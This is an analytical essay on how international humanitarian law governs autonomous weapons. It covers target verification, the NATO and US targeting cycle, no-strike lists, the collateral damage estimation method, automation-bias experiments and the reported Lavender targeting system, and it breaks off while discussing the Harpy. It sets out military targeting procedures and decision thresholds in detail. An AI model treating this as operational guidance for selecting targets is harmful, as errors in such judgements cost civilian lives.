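# Reviewing legal judgements on targets and carrying them into an autonomous weapon's behaviour before it engages

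## What the law requires before an attack and what changes with an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Some have been in service for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, dates from 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, as Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to rifles and bombs. Before an attack, it requires attackers to reach certain conclusions about the target and any civilians near it. With an autonomous weapon, they must still reach those conclusions, but they do so earlier and with less knowledge of what the weapon will strike.

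A drone crew attacking a rocket launcher ordinarily finds it on a screen, watches it for a while, looks at what stands around it and fires a guided missile. The crew knows which launcher it is attacking, where the launcher stands and roughly when the missile will arrive. The crew's unit could instead send a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. The unit gives it a stretch of hills to search, two hours and a stored description of that type of launcher. If its sensors pick up an object that fits the description, it attacks. Nobody in the unit chose that particular launcher, and possibly nobody ever saw it. The Israeli Harpy works in roughly this way against radars. According to Sari, it searches a predefined area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks any match without human confirmation.

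### The rules for every attack

The relevant rules are those on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so firing a ship's gun at the adversary only to protect the ship is also an attack.

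Distinction means that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it passes two tests. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher passes the first test by its nature. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a hotel, which passes the first test only while troops lodge there. Where there is doubt about a house, a school or a place of worship, the Protocol presumes civilian use.

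People's status can change even faster. Civilians are protected from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers become protected if they clearly surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, as long as they do not commit a hostile act or try to escape.

An attack on a lawful objective still breaks the rule of proportionality if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could expect before the attack, which on the ICRC's reading includes indirect harm that was reasonably foreseeable. The treaty gives no formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, so someone has to weigh them for each attack, given the target, its surroundings and the circumstances at the time.

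Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules work. Article 57 of the Protocol opens with a general duty of constant care to spare civilians and then sets out specific ones:

- **Verify.** Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no special protection covers it.
- **Choose the means.** They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. That could mean a smaller warhead, or waiting until the road is empty.
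- **Refrain.** They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.
- **Cancel or suspend.** The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.

The article also requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several objectives would yield a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

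Proportionality applies only to an attack on a military objective, so, as Sari points out, verification has to come before any weighing of harm against advantage. Article 57 places the first three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not say who must cancel or suspend one. This omission makes little difference with the drone crew, because the people who verified the launcher are still looking at it when a bus pulls up. With the loitering munition, it is much less clear who would notice such a change. IIHL (2021), a round-table paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, treats precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. It places the obligation on whoever has both the authority and the practical ability to act, and it rejects the view of some states that certain precautions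 concern only commanders above a given level.

### Which states the treaty binds

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* entry lists more than 170 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, China, France and the United Kingdom. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified. India, Israel and Türkiye are not listed. Several of the states outside the treaty have large armed forces, and Israel builds the Harpy.

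Customary law fills most of this gap. A customary rule arises from general practice that states accept as law, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty on the subject. The ICRC's study of customary IHL includes distinction (Rules 1 and 7) and proportionality (Rule 14). Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on IHL, traces the central duty of precautions to Rule 15 of the study, and Sari traces target verification to Rule 16. The study is evidence of custom but is not itself binding, so a government can dispute its wording. Still, American and Israeli commanders cannot treat verification as optional merely because their states have not ratified the treaty.

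Parties have also declared how they interpret the text, and some of these declarations bear directly on autonomous weapons. The Dutch Treaty Database records Algeria's declaration that "everything feasible" refers to what is feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Austria declared that the information actually available when a commander decides is determinative. Both declarations protect a commander from being judged in hindsight. But if the commander decides at 10:00 and the weapon strikes at 11:40, it matters a good deal which moment counts as "the time". Australia measures military advantage over the attack as a whole, not over isolated parts of it. Applying this to a weapon that can strike several times requires deciding whether "the attack" is one strike or the entire flight, and the ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ. The ICRC itself considers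 each selection and engagement of a specific target a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The opening definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons and is similar to the text that states are negotiating at the United Nations. The ICRC explains that after a person activates the weapon, information from its surroundings triggers the use of force. Sensors detect heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar signal, and software compares it with a target profile, the stored features of the kind of thing the weapon should attack. None of this needs artificial intelligence, so the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them because a mine typically reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose among candidates. The disagreement has little effect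 on weapons like the Harpy, which meet both definitions.

Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on whether a person selected the specific target beforehand, not on how much software steers the weapon. The definition therefore excludes a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a crew, or homes in on a particular radar the crew has already picked.

Activation is the moment after which the weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. For some weapons this is the launch, but a munition could also fly for half an hour under an operator's control before someone switches it to autonomous mode. Engagement is the use of force against a specific target. It may follow activation by seconds when a ship's gun is defending against a missile, or by hours when a munition is searching hills.

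A decision-support system is software that informs human targeting decisions and applies no force itself. The US military's Project Maven, for instance, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Such software may feed information to a weapon, but the ICRC does not regard the combination as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. The distinction can be small in practice, since Sari observes that some of these tools may reduce the operator's decision to confirmation. A single mission can also use both kinds of system. A decision-support system might propose the hills where launchers are probably hiding, and a commander might then send an autonomous weapon to search them.

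### Weapon review and mission judgement

Lawyers examine autonomous weapons at two separate points, and the two examinations are easy to confuse. The weapon review comes first, often years before any mission. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review concerns a type of weapon and its expected uses. States outside the Protocol may also conduct reviews. The US Army, for example, has a regulation on the legal review of weapons.

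The legal judgement on a mission is a person's conclusion that a given attack, with this weapon, in this place and period, would satisfy IHL. A favourable weapon review cannot replace that judgement, because a weapon that passed its review can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC distinguishes the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks from the prohibition on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The weapon review covers the second prohibition, which applies if, in the normal or expected circumstances of a weapon's use, users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. As an example of an indiscriminate attack, the ICRC describes a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against a certain type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Using the same weapon in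 an empty desert might not raise this problem.

The mission judgement still relies on the review. If the testers flew the munition only over open ground in clear weather, their results are little guide to how it will behave over a town in fog, and whoever plans the mission needs to know that. Software that changes its own behaviour after activation is harder to deal with, because the weapon in flight may no longer behave like the one the reviewers examined. The ICRC concludes that a machine-learning weapon whose effects a commander could not reasonably anticipate would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

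### The people involved

Four people appear in almost any account of such a mission, though in a large headquarters each may be a whole staff.

The commander decides whether to attack and is responsible for that decision. Usually only the commander can judge how much destroying an enemy launcher is worth on a given day, because that depends on which friendly troops are within its range and what else the plan involves. Destroying an identical launcher a week later may bring a very different advantage.

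The operator sets up and activates the weapon and, where a data link exists, monitors it. The operator also has the most current knowledge of local conditions, such as low cloud, jamming on the link or a sensor that has given odd readings since morning. The file that the commander approved is unlikely to include any of this.

Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Conventions and the Protocol. The commander decides, and the adviser contributes knowledge of how the law treats doubtful cases and of the rules of engagement. These rules are orders on when and how a force may use its weapons, and they are often stricter than the law.

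No article in the Protocol addresses the engineer, who may be in another country when the munition flies. Yet the engineer may be the only one of the four who knows what the target profile consists of, how many launchers the test data contained, or that a truck-mounted crane seen from above at dusk matches the profile too often. A legal adviser who is not told about the crane will give advice based on a mistaken understanding of how the weapon behaves.

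The ICRC holds that users must understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects in the specific circumstances, including the risk of malfunction and of enemy deception. No single member of this group knows all of that, so they must share what they know before activation. States have yet to clarify how their separate contributions add up to one legally responsible decision, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under IIHL's criterion of authority plus practical ability, an operator who can still call the munition back has a duty to do so when the facts change. The engineer who knows about the crane probably does not have that duty, because the engineer has no control over the flight.

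### From judgement to engagement

For the loitering munition, the path from a legal judgement to a strike has six steps.

1. **Judgement.** The commander and planners conclude that attacking launchers of this type, in these hills, during these two hours, would satisfy IHL.
2. **Review.** The legal adviser, and any higher authority whose approval the orders require, test that conclusion. This is a review of the mission and has nothing to do with Article 36.
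3. **Settings.** The operator turns the approved judgement into mission settings: the edges of the area, the time limit, the target type and the number of engagements allowed.
4. **Check.** Someone confirms that the settings match what the commander approved, and that the weapon will follow them.
5. **Activation.** The weapon can now select and engage without further human action.
6. **Engagement.** It applies force to one particular object.

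People do the legal work in the first four steps. After the fifth, what they can do depends on the weapon and its communications link. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. But Boulanin and colleagues point out that such weapons can also work when communications fail or the enemy blocks the signal, and then nobody can call the munition back.

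The central difficulty lies between the second step and the sixth. The commander decides about a class of targets in a given place and period, and the weapon later attacks one particular object. Suppose that at 10:00 the commander's judgement is sound for every launcher known to be in the hills. At 11:40 one of them pulls into a farmyard where several families have taken shelter. The launcher is still a military objective and still matches the profile, but the expected civilian harm has increased, and the profile describes only launchers. A drone crew could have seen the families and held fire.

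In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore assess, when activating the weapon, every strike it could make throughout the area and for the whole period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Sari doubts that a user can fully meet the duty of verification at activation, because he reads the duty as applying to the actual object, which nobody has identified yet.

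Boulanin and colleagues describe two competing readings of IHL. Under the first, the law regulates effects, so armed forces may divide the work between people and machines however they like as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. The ICRC takes the second position, holding that machines may carry out technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful. A commander who holds the first view could rely on a very reliable target profile for part of the verification. A commander who holds the second would treat even a perfect match as only a sensor result, whose legal weight depends on what people had established about the hills before the munition took off.

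## How a target's legal assessment is made and reviewed

Armed forces learn most of what they know about a target through the joint targeting cycle, a staff procedure that starts long before a weapon is launched. Two public manuals, NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), divide the cycle into six phases. An autonomous weapon would still depend on most of these phases. Sari expects such weapons to take over only some tasks near the end of the cycle, such as matching an object against a stored profile, because a munition can process far less information than a headquarters.

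Manuals describe how staffs should work, which is not always how they do. They also leave out a good deal of fighting. NATO's procedures, for example, do not apply to close combat and do not limit self-defence.

### From suspicion to an approved target

Suppose analysts suspect that a fruit-packing warehouse outside a town supplies rockets to the launchers in the hills.

The first phase ends before anyone looks at the warehouse. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approves the rules of engagement and the broad sets of targets the force may act against. This guidance may be stricter than IHL but never more permissive. Planners write it into a targeting annex to the operation plan, along with the criteria for identifying a target, the method for estimating collateral damage, the commanders who may approve attacks and the records that staffs must archive. Reviewers later check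 each target against both the annex and the law.

Target development is the second phase, and most of the factual and legal work on the warehouse happens here. Analysts open an electronic target folder, which in US practice holds the intelligence, operational, planning and legal information on a single entity. They must record what the warehouse is, where it stands, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. They then work out how losing it would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. The entry on what the warehouse does matters most to a lawyer, because a packing plant is a civilian object but can become a military objective if, for example, someone uses it to store rockets.

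NATO next requires quality control, in which intelligence staff check that the information about the target is accurate. Staff at least one command level above the joint task force coordinate this check and draw on specialists elsewhere to reach a wider consensus about what the target does. This should help because people who build the case for a target often miss its weaknesses.

The closest American equivalent, vetting by the intelligence agencies, is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' replies do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. This is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts, but the commander has to suspect that a target is doubtful before outsiders look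 at it, so a warehouse that everyone wrongly takes for an ordinary ammunition store might never be vetted.

The folder then goes to a target validation board. Under NATO doctrine, the commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations staff, intelligence staff and a legal adviser. The board considers whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether action against it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are accurate and credible. It can put the warehouse on the joint target list or, if conditions apply, on the restricted target list. A restriction must state precisely what it limits, how long it lasts and who may lift it. "Only between midnight and 04:00, until the task force commander decides otherwise" is precise enough, but nobody could tell whether an attack had complied with "Take care with workers".

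Validation alone does not authorise an attack. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement and notes that calling something a "target" does not imply that engaging it is lawful. In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the warehouse and estimate the damage around it. Under the American manual, they make a separate estimate for each suitable type of weapon, which lets a commander compare them. In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to attack.

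Units plan and carry out the attack in the fifth phase. Before they fire, they need positive identification, which NATO defines as reasonable certainty that an object is a valid military objective. The identification has to cover both function and location, so a crew that has found the right building must also confirm how it is being used. If the trucks have gone and families are carrying mattresses inside, the building's function has probably changed.

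The crew can notice such a change only if it knows why the warehouse was on the list. The Joint Chiefs want headquarters to give unit planners the reasoning behind a target as well as the tasking, partly because headquarters may have used nominal weapon data while the unit has more current data. NATO adds that prior validation does not relieve lower commanders of their own legal responsibilities. They may rely on the facts available to them, but they are also responsible for facts they should reasonably have obtained.

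The last phase assesses the results, including any civilian casualties, and feeds them into later decisions.

NATO says legal advisers should take part from the beginning and can ask for particular intelligence if they need it to give advice. It also requires formal records of the decision-making and any advice given, especially in the second phase, when the board validates the target, and the fourth, when the commander approves it. An investigator would also want a good record of the final identification, since that is the last chance to notice that the conclusions of the earlier phases have gone out of date.

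### When the staff has minutes

Everything above describes deliberate targeting, in which the staff knows the target exists and has time to work on it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for this, usually within the current 24 hours. An example is a launcher that drives out of a barn and may be gone in fifteen minutes.

The staff then works through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The legal questions are the same as before. Staff positively identify the launcher in the "fix" step. While sensors track it, they watch how civilians move around it. In the "target" step, someone has to validate the launcher, check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage and approve the attack. These steps can overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may find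 and fix a target almost simultaneously and then go through a much shorter approval process.

When time is short, the staff mainly loses independent scrutiny. The target may have no folder, or one with little in it. Higher headquarters probably has no time for quality control, and one officer may have to answer questions that a board would have divided among several people. Under American doctrine, such targets may be described in less detail, and a target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. NATO acknowledges that engaging a time-sensitive target may mean accepting more risk.

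The legal standard stays the same when there is less time. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, though less is feasible in five minutes than in five days. But an attacker who could have waited for another drone pass cannot excuse a mistake by saying that the procedure was dynamic.

Forces can do much of the legal work before those few minutes begin. The Joint Chiefs describe an attack in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. US forces had tracked the target until they knew its pattern of activity, and they had used radio broadcasts and posters to tell friendly civilians to avoid activities in the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Imagery staff assessed the likely collateral damage, and an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and attacked. The US assessed that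 the attack killed eight enemy personnel. The military chose this case to illustrate good practice, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks go wrong.

In doctrine, an on-call target is one for which staff plan the attack in advance without fixing a time, then carry it out dynamically once they locate the target. Sending a loitering munition after launchers is similar, but in an on-call attack a person still looks at what the sensors have found, whereas the last person to review the munition's attack sees only a description of a type of launcher and a map of the hills.

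### No-strike lists

A no-strike list records places and objects that international law or policy protects from attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. Something missing from the list is not automatically a lawful target. An unlisted school has the same legal protection as a listed one, and an area with no entries may simply not have been surveyed.

Somebody also has to maintain the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) sets out separate steps for identifying and nominating an entity, verifying the entry, approving the list, distributing it and changing an entry's status. Mistakes can occur at any of these steps. A clinic may move across the street, or an updated list may reach headquarters but not the aircraft. In 2015 a US gunship struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the list.

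Listed objects can lose their protection. In NATO's example, the enemy uses an empty hospital as a command post. The building may become a lawful target if medical treatment there has stopped, but it keeps its protected status if treatment continues, even with the command post inside. Additional Protocol I also requires a warning before an attack on a medical unit that the enemy has misused. If the North Atlantic Council or NATO's supreme commander listed the object, the staff must get its removal from the list approved before anyone attacks it.

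The US law of war manual, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, describes these lists more loosely, as lists of objects that need additional review or higher-level approval before an attack. This description is closer than the name to how the lists work in practice. Someone senior has to decide afresh whether a listed object can be attacked, and how much protection the list gives depends on whether that person receives the evidence for the object's change of status, not just a request to remove the entry.

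### Collateral damage estimates and who decides

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) documents the American method for forecasting civilian harm, which later editions have revised. NATO has no method of its own and uses this one. It has five levels, each requiring more detail than the last:

1. The analyst confirms that the staff has identified the target, and looks for civilian objects or special hazards, such as stored chemicals, within a wide radius.
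2. The analyst considers the size of the target and the general class of weapon, for instance guided or unguided.
3. The analyst uses the effects of a particular weapon and warhead.
4. The analyst refines the result with details such as the fuze, the direction of attack and the construction of nearby buildings.
5. If civilian objects are still at risk, the analyst estimates casualties, using figures for how many people occupy such buildings by day and by night.

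The analyst can stop at the first level where the calculated hazard area contains no civilian object of concern. Suppose a clinic is 90 metres from the warehouse. It is well inside the hazard radius at the first level, and perhaps still inside at the third. A fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is under the floor may reduce the radius to 60 metres, in which case the assessment ends at the fourth level.

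An attack with a low result can still hurt people. The method does not account for passers-by, and its estimates apply only to the conditions the analyst entered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that even minor variations in the targeting can change the expected effects. An estimate made for 02:00 is of very little use to a commander considering the same attack at 08:00, when forty packers have started work.

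The estimate also affects who makes the decision. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council authorises a level of collateral damage, the supreme commander may retain some of that authority, and the task force commander can delegate authority for lower levels to subordinates. A target that exceeds a commander's authority must be referred to a higher commander or body. To use invented numbers, if a component commander could approve attacks with an estimate of up to two civilian casualties and the task force commander up to ten, an estimate of six would go to the task force commander. In the US system, targets expected to exceed the criteria set for the theatre go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. NATO members can add limits of their own, and a national representative at headquarters can refer a target to their home country or veto its participation.

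Governments can move these thresholds without changing the law or the method. During the campaign against the Islamic State, the head of US Central Command at first had to decide on any strike that might cause civilian casualties. The coalition later passed that decision to the task force commander or his deputy, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports. A commander closer to the fighting may know the situation better and decide faster, but fewer superiors then have the chance to reject the strike.

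Staffs also have a reason to lower the estimate of civilian casualties. They can do so by choosing a smaller warhead or attacking at night, which reduces the danger to civilians, as intended. But if they lower it by assuming that half the families near the warehouse have left, the civilians are no safer and a more junior commander now decides on the strike. A reviewer who sees only the final estimate can't tell which kind of change was made, so the file should keep the earlier estimates and the reasons for changing them.

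US doctrine used to include a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which an attack needed higher approval. It dropped the term in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such values force a conversation about what harm is acceptable before an operation begins. The Department of Defense replied that its estimation process is rigorous and routinely updated. Both points could be true, since a better forecast of deaths does not determine how many are acceptable. However, staffs may start to treat any number below a cut-off as approved.

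Both manuals reject that reading. The Joint Chiefs do not allow the decision to be made by a numerical process alone, and NATO requires the commander to judge whether the harm would be excessive even when the estimate is within the authorised level. Six expected casualties might be proportionate if the warehouse supplies every launcher in range of a city, but excessive if it holds a dozen old rockets.

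### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

A legal adviser could receive a file on the warehouse that reads "rocket storage, confidence high, collateral damage low". The adviser can approve it or refuse it, but has nothing to argue with. A file that allows for disagreement would look more like this:

- Drone images from 3 and 5 May show trucks of a type used by the enemy's rocket units arriving at night. An informant reported crates on 2 May but has not been inside.
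- The warehouse counts as a military objective because of its present use as a store. It stops being one if the rockets leave and the enemy has no plans to use it again.
- About forty people work there from 06:00 to 18:00. Nobody has appeared at night, though there may be a watchman.
- Destroying the store would leave the launchers without rockets for roughly two days.
- The staff considered attacking the trucks on the road and rejected this because displaced families use it.
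- One analyst thinks that the crates contain spare parts for farm machinery.

The dates matter because a photograph from 5 May is good evidence on 6 May but rather weak evidence on 25 May. The informant's entry shows that one sighting was of trucks and the other of closed crates, so they are not two confirmations of the rockets, though they may look like it. If the analyst's dissent had disappeared during quality control, "confidence high" would have been misleading even if most of the staff were confident. Listing the rejected alternative lets the reviewer ask whether the families use the road at 03:00.

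After reading this file, the adviser could object on three grounds. First, she might dispute the facts, in this case whether there are rockets in the warehouse. More imagery could settle that, and intelligence staff are usually better placed than lawyers to judge it. Sari distinguishes gathering information from assessing its reliability, and thinks assessing reliability is harder to automate because a report's credibility often depends on qualitative judgement.

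She might accept the facts but dispute their legal characterisation. If the warehouse instead contained only fruit, which the enemy exports to pay its soldiers, everyone could agree on what is in the building and still disagree about whether it is a military objective. Under the American interpretation, an object can be a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, so there would at least be an argument for attacking the warehouse. Many other states and lawyers reject this interpretation as too broad. More surveillance would not resolve the disagreement, which could lead one nation in a coalition to refuse a target that another has validated.

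Or she might accept both but think that the attack would cause excessive harm. This is the hardest objection to review, because the treaty gives no way to weigh a two-day rocket shortage against a watchman's life. She can check that the commander assumed a realistic advantage, used the right estimate and had no less harmful alternative. Beyond that, she is comparing her judgement with that of the person who has authority to decide.

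Different people have to address these objections, and each can easily assume that another has done the checking. A lawyer may advise that the attack is lawful if the intelligence is correct, but the commander may hear only that it is lawful, and nobody looks at the crates again. An adviser from another country may also receive an estimate without being able to examine how the analyst produced it. NATO notes that detailed weapons data usually stays with the states that own the weapons and may not be available to every ally.

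### Whether review works under pressure

Even a good file helps only if someone reads it critically. When a machine has supplied the recommendation, the reader may trust it too much, a known risk called automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The result is fairly encouraging for training, but it also implies that a short introductory course might make people more inclined to defer to the algorithm.

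*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that more closely resembled a decision to kill. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it.

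Both experiments used members of the public, who had no legal training and no target folder. Participants in the second experiment also saw the evidence only briefly, so it was not unreasonable for them to defer to the robot if they believed it had seen more. A legal adviser with an afternoon and a full file is in a much stronger position, but I would not expect that advantage to remain if the adviser had only seconds.

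In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender, an Israeli military system, had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. He based his report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One of them said officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats the 20-second figure and also gives a reported error rate of 10 per cent and a reported allowance of up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking Hamas member.

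The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Some targets could still have received only a 20-second check despite these directives, and no published target files show which kind of review was typical.

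If the reported figures are right, one officer could approve 180 people in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrongly marked. Checking that the target is a man would catch a woman using her brother's phone, but not a civilian man whose calls and movements happen to resemble a militant's. Such a system is likely to make that second kind of error.

Lavender is a decision-support system, and people decided whether to attack, so the case is evidence about human review, not about how autonomous weapons behave. It weakens the assumption that a person's approval is a safeguard in itself. With an autonomous weapon, a reviewer might approve one target profile and one area instead of 180 names, which leaves far more time for each decision. But a mistake in that approval can recur in every later engagement.

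### The supply of reviewers

The time available to review each target depends partly on the number of qualified staff. Under NATO doctrine, a targeting staff should include at least intelligence, operations and legal representatives. The doctrine sets no ratio of lawyers to targets, so a headquarters can double its output of targets, halve the time its legal adviser spends on each, and still comply.

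Estimating collateral damage is quicker to teach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) list a five-day course of about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises, that qualifies analysts in the method. That may well be enough to learn the procedure, but judging whether the expected harm is excessive takes a different skill, and that judgement stays with the commander and their advisers.

Several changes in the United States since 2025 have affected the people who do this work. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to orders. The following month, American newspapers reported plans to close the Pentagon offices that work on reducing civilian harm. In September, the Associated Press reported that Hegseth had approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to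 serve as temporary immigration judges.

Replacing two generals may make the lawyers in operations centres more hesitant to object, but it does not reduce their number. Lending out several hundred lawyers could, depending on which jobs they leave. The effects of losing civilian-harm staff would probably appear more slowly, as population data goes out of date and nobody studies past mistakes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any particular review has become worse, because the files are secret.

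### Where machines could help the reviewer

Software might also improve review. A tired officer can overlook a clinic on a list of several thousand entries, and a program that compares coordinates will miss it much less often. The program could also warn that the latest image of the warehouse is nineteen days old, or that someone changed the bomb after the analyst made the estimate. These tasks are narrow, and a person can check the results.

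A more ambitious use is corroboration, and Sari notes that automated tools increasingly support validation by comparing a proposed target with several independent data sources. But sources that appear independent may share an origin. If a phone's location placed a man at an address, and a second database took the address from the same phone, the program will report two matches from one piece of evidence. A reviewer needs to see where each match came from, just as with the informant and the crates.

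It probably also matters when the reviewer sees the machine's conclusion. An adviser could first record a provisional view based on the underlying evidence, then compare it with the recommendation. This may not be enough, because the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study also formed a view first and often abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Requiring a written reason for each change of mind might help, and would at least leave a record. Software could also search for evidence against a target as well as for it, such as signs that the warehouse is still packing fruit.

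All of this takes time. Software can speed up the work, but it can also add to it by identifying more targets. If one program halves the work of checking a target while another triples the number of targets, the legal adviser has less time for each target than before.

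## Which legal judgements can be completed before the weapon is activated

Before activating a loitering munition, its users can decide that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets, but they cannot examine the particular launcher it will hit. Lawyers disagree about whether the users can still complete the legal assessment before activation. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that part of it has to happen afterwards and that the weapon may carry out that part. The ICRC argues that people must complete all of it beforehand, and that armed forces should accept tight limits on the weapon to make this possible.

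### The four components of target verification

Article 57 treats verifying a target as if it were a single act. Sari divides it into four components:

- **Gathering information.** The attacker collects evidence about the object and its surroundings, such as drone images of a vehicle under some trees.
- **Assessing reliability.** The attacker works out how far to trust that evidence. The images may be a week old, or the vehicle may be a decoy.
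- **Characterising the target in law.** The attacker decides whether such an object is a military objective and whether any special protection covers it.
- **Individuation.** The attacker confirms that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that the first three steps were about.

Only the legal characterisation appears expressly in the treaty. Sari derives the first two components from the word "verify", because verifying something requires collecting evidence and, as a separate step, testing it. The US law of war manual likewise puts a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among the feasible precautions. Sari derives individuation from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular people and objects. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives does not yet know whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or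 an ice-cream van. The van example comes from Sari's shorter version of the argument, *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

Practice and case law also support him. The Norwegian military manual requires those planning an attack on a person to locate "the right person". In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the judges looked at who was targeted in specific incidents and refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. But none of this material was about weapons that find their own targets. It is good evidence that verification concerns particular objects, but weaker evidence on whether a sound judgement about a group of objects can cover each of its members.

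A drone crew that has picked out a launcher on a screen can complete all four components before firing. If the munition will search for launchers itself, its users can characterise the type in law and learn a good deal about the hills, but they have no object to individuate. Better staff work would not change this, because anyone who individuated the launcher before activation would also have selected it, and the weapon would no longer be selecting its own target.

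Users can, however, decide beforehand how certain it must be that a target is lawful before the weapon attacks, though the law sets no figure. Sari notes that the British manual gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. He thinks the necessary certainty varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A drone crew can adjust to both as it watches, but the munition's users have to choose a confidence threshold in advance, and one that would be reasonable in a tank battle may be reckless on a quiet road.

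### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari applies the four components to two Israeli weapons, relying mainly on their manufacturers for the technical details.

A crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where any radar is. Before launch, people have already decided that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, compiled the library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. The weapon then searches for radars and matches their signals itself, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

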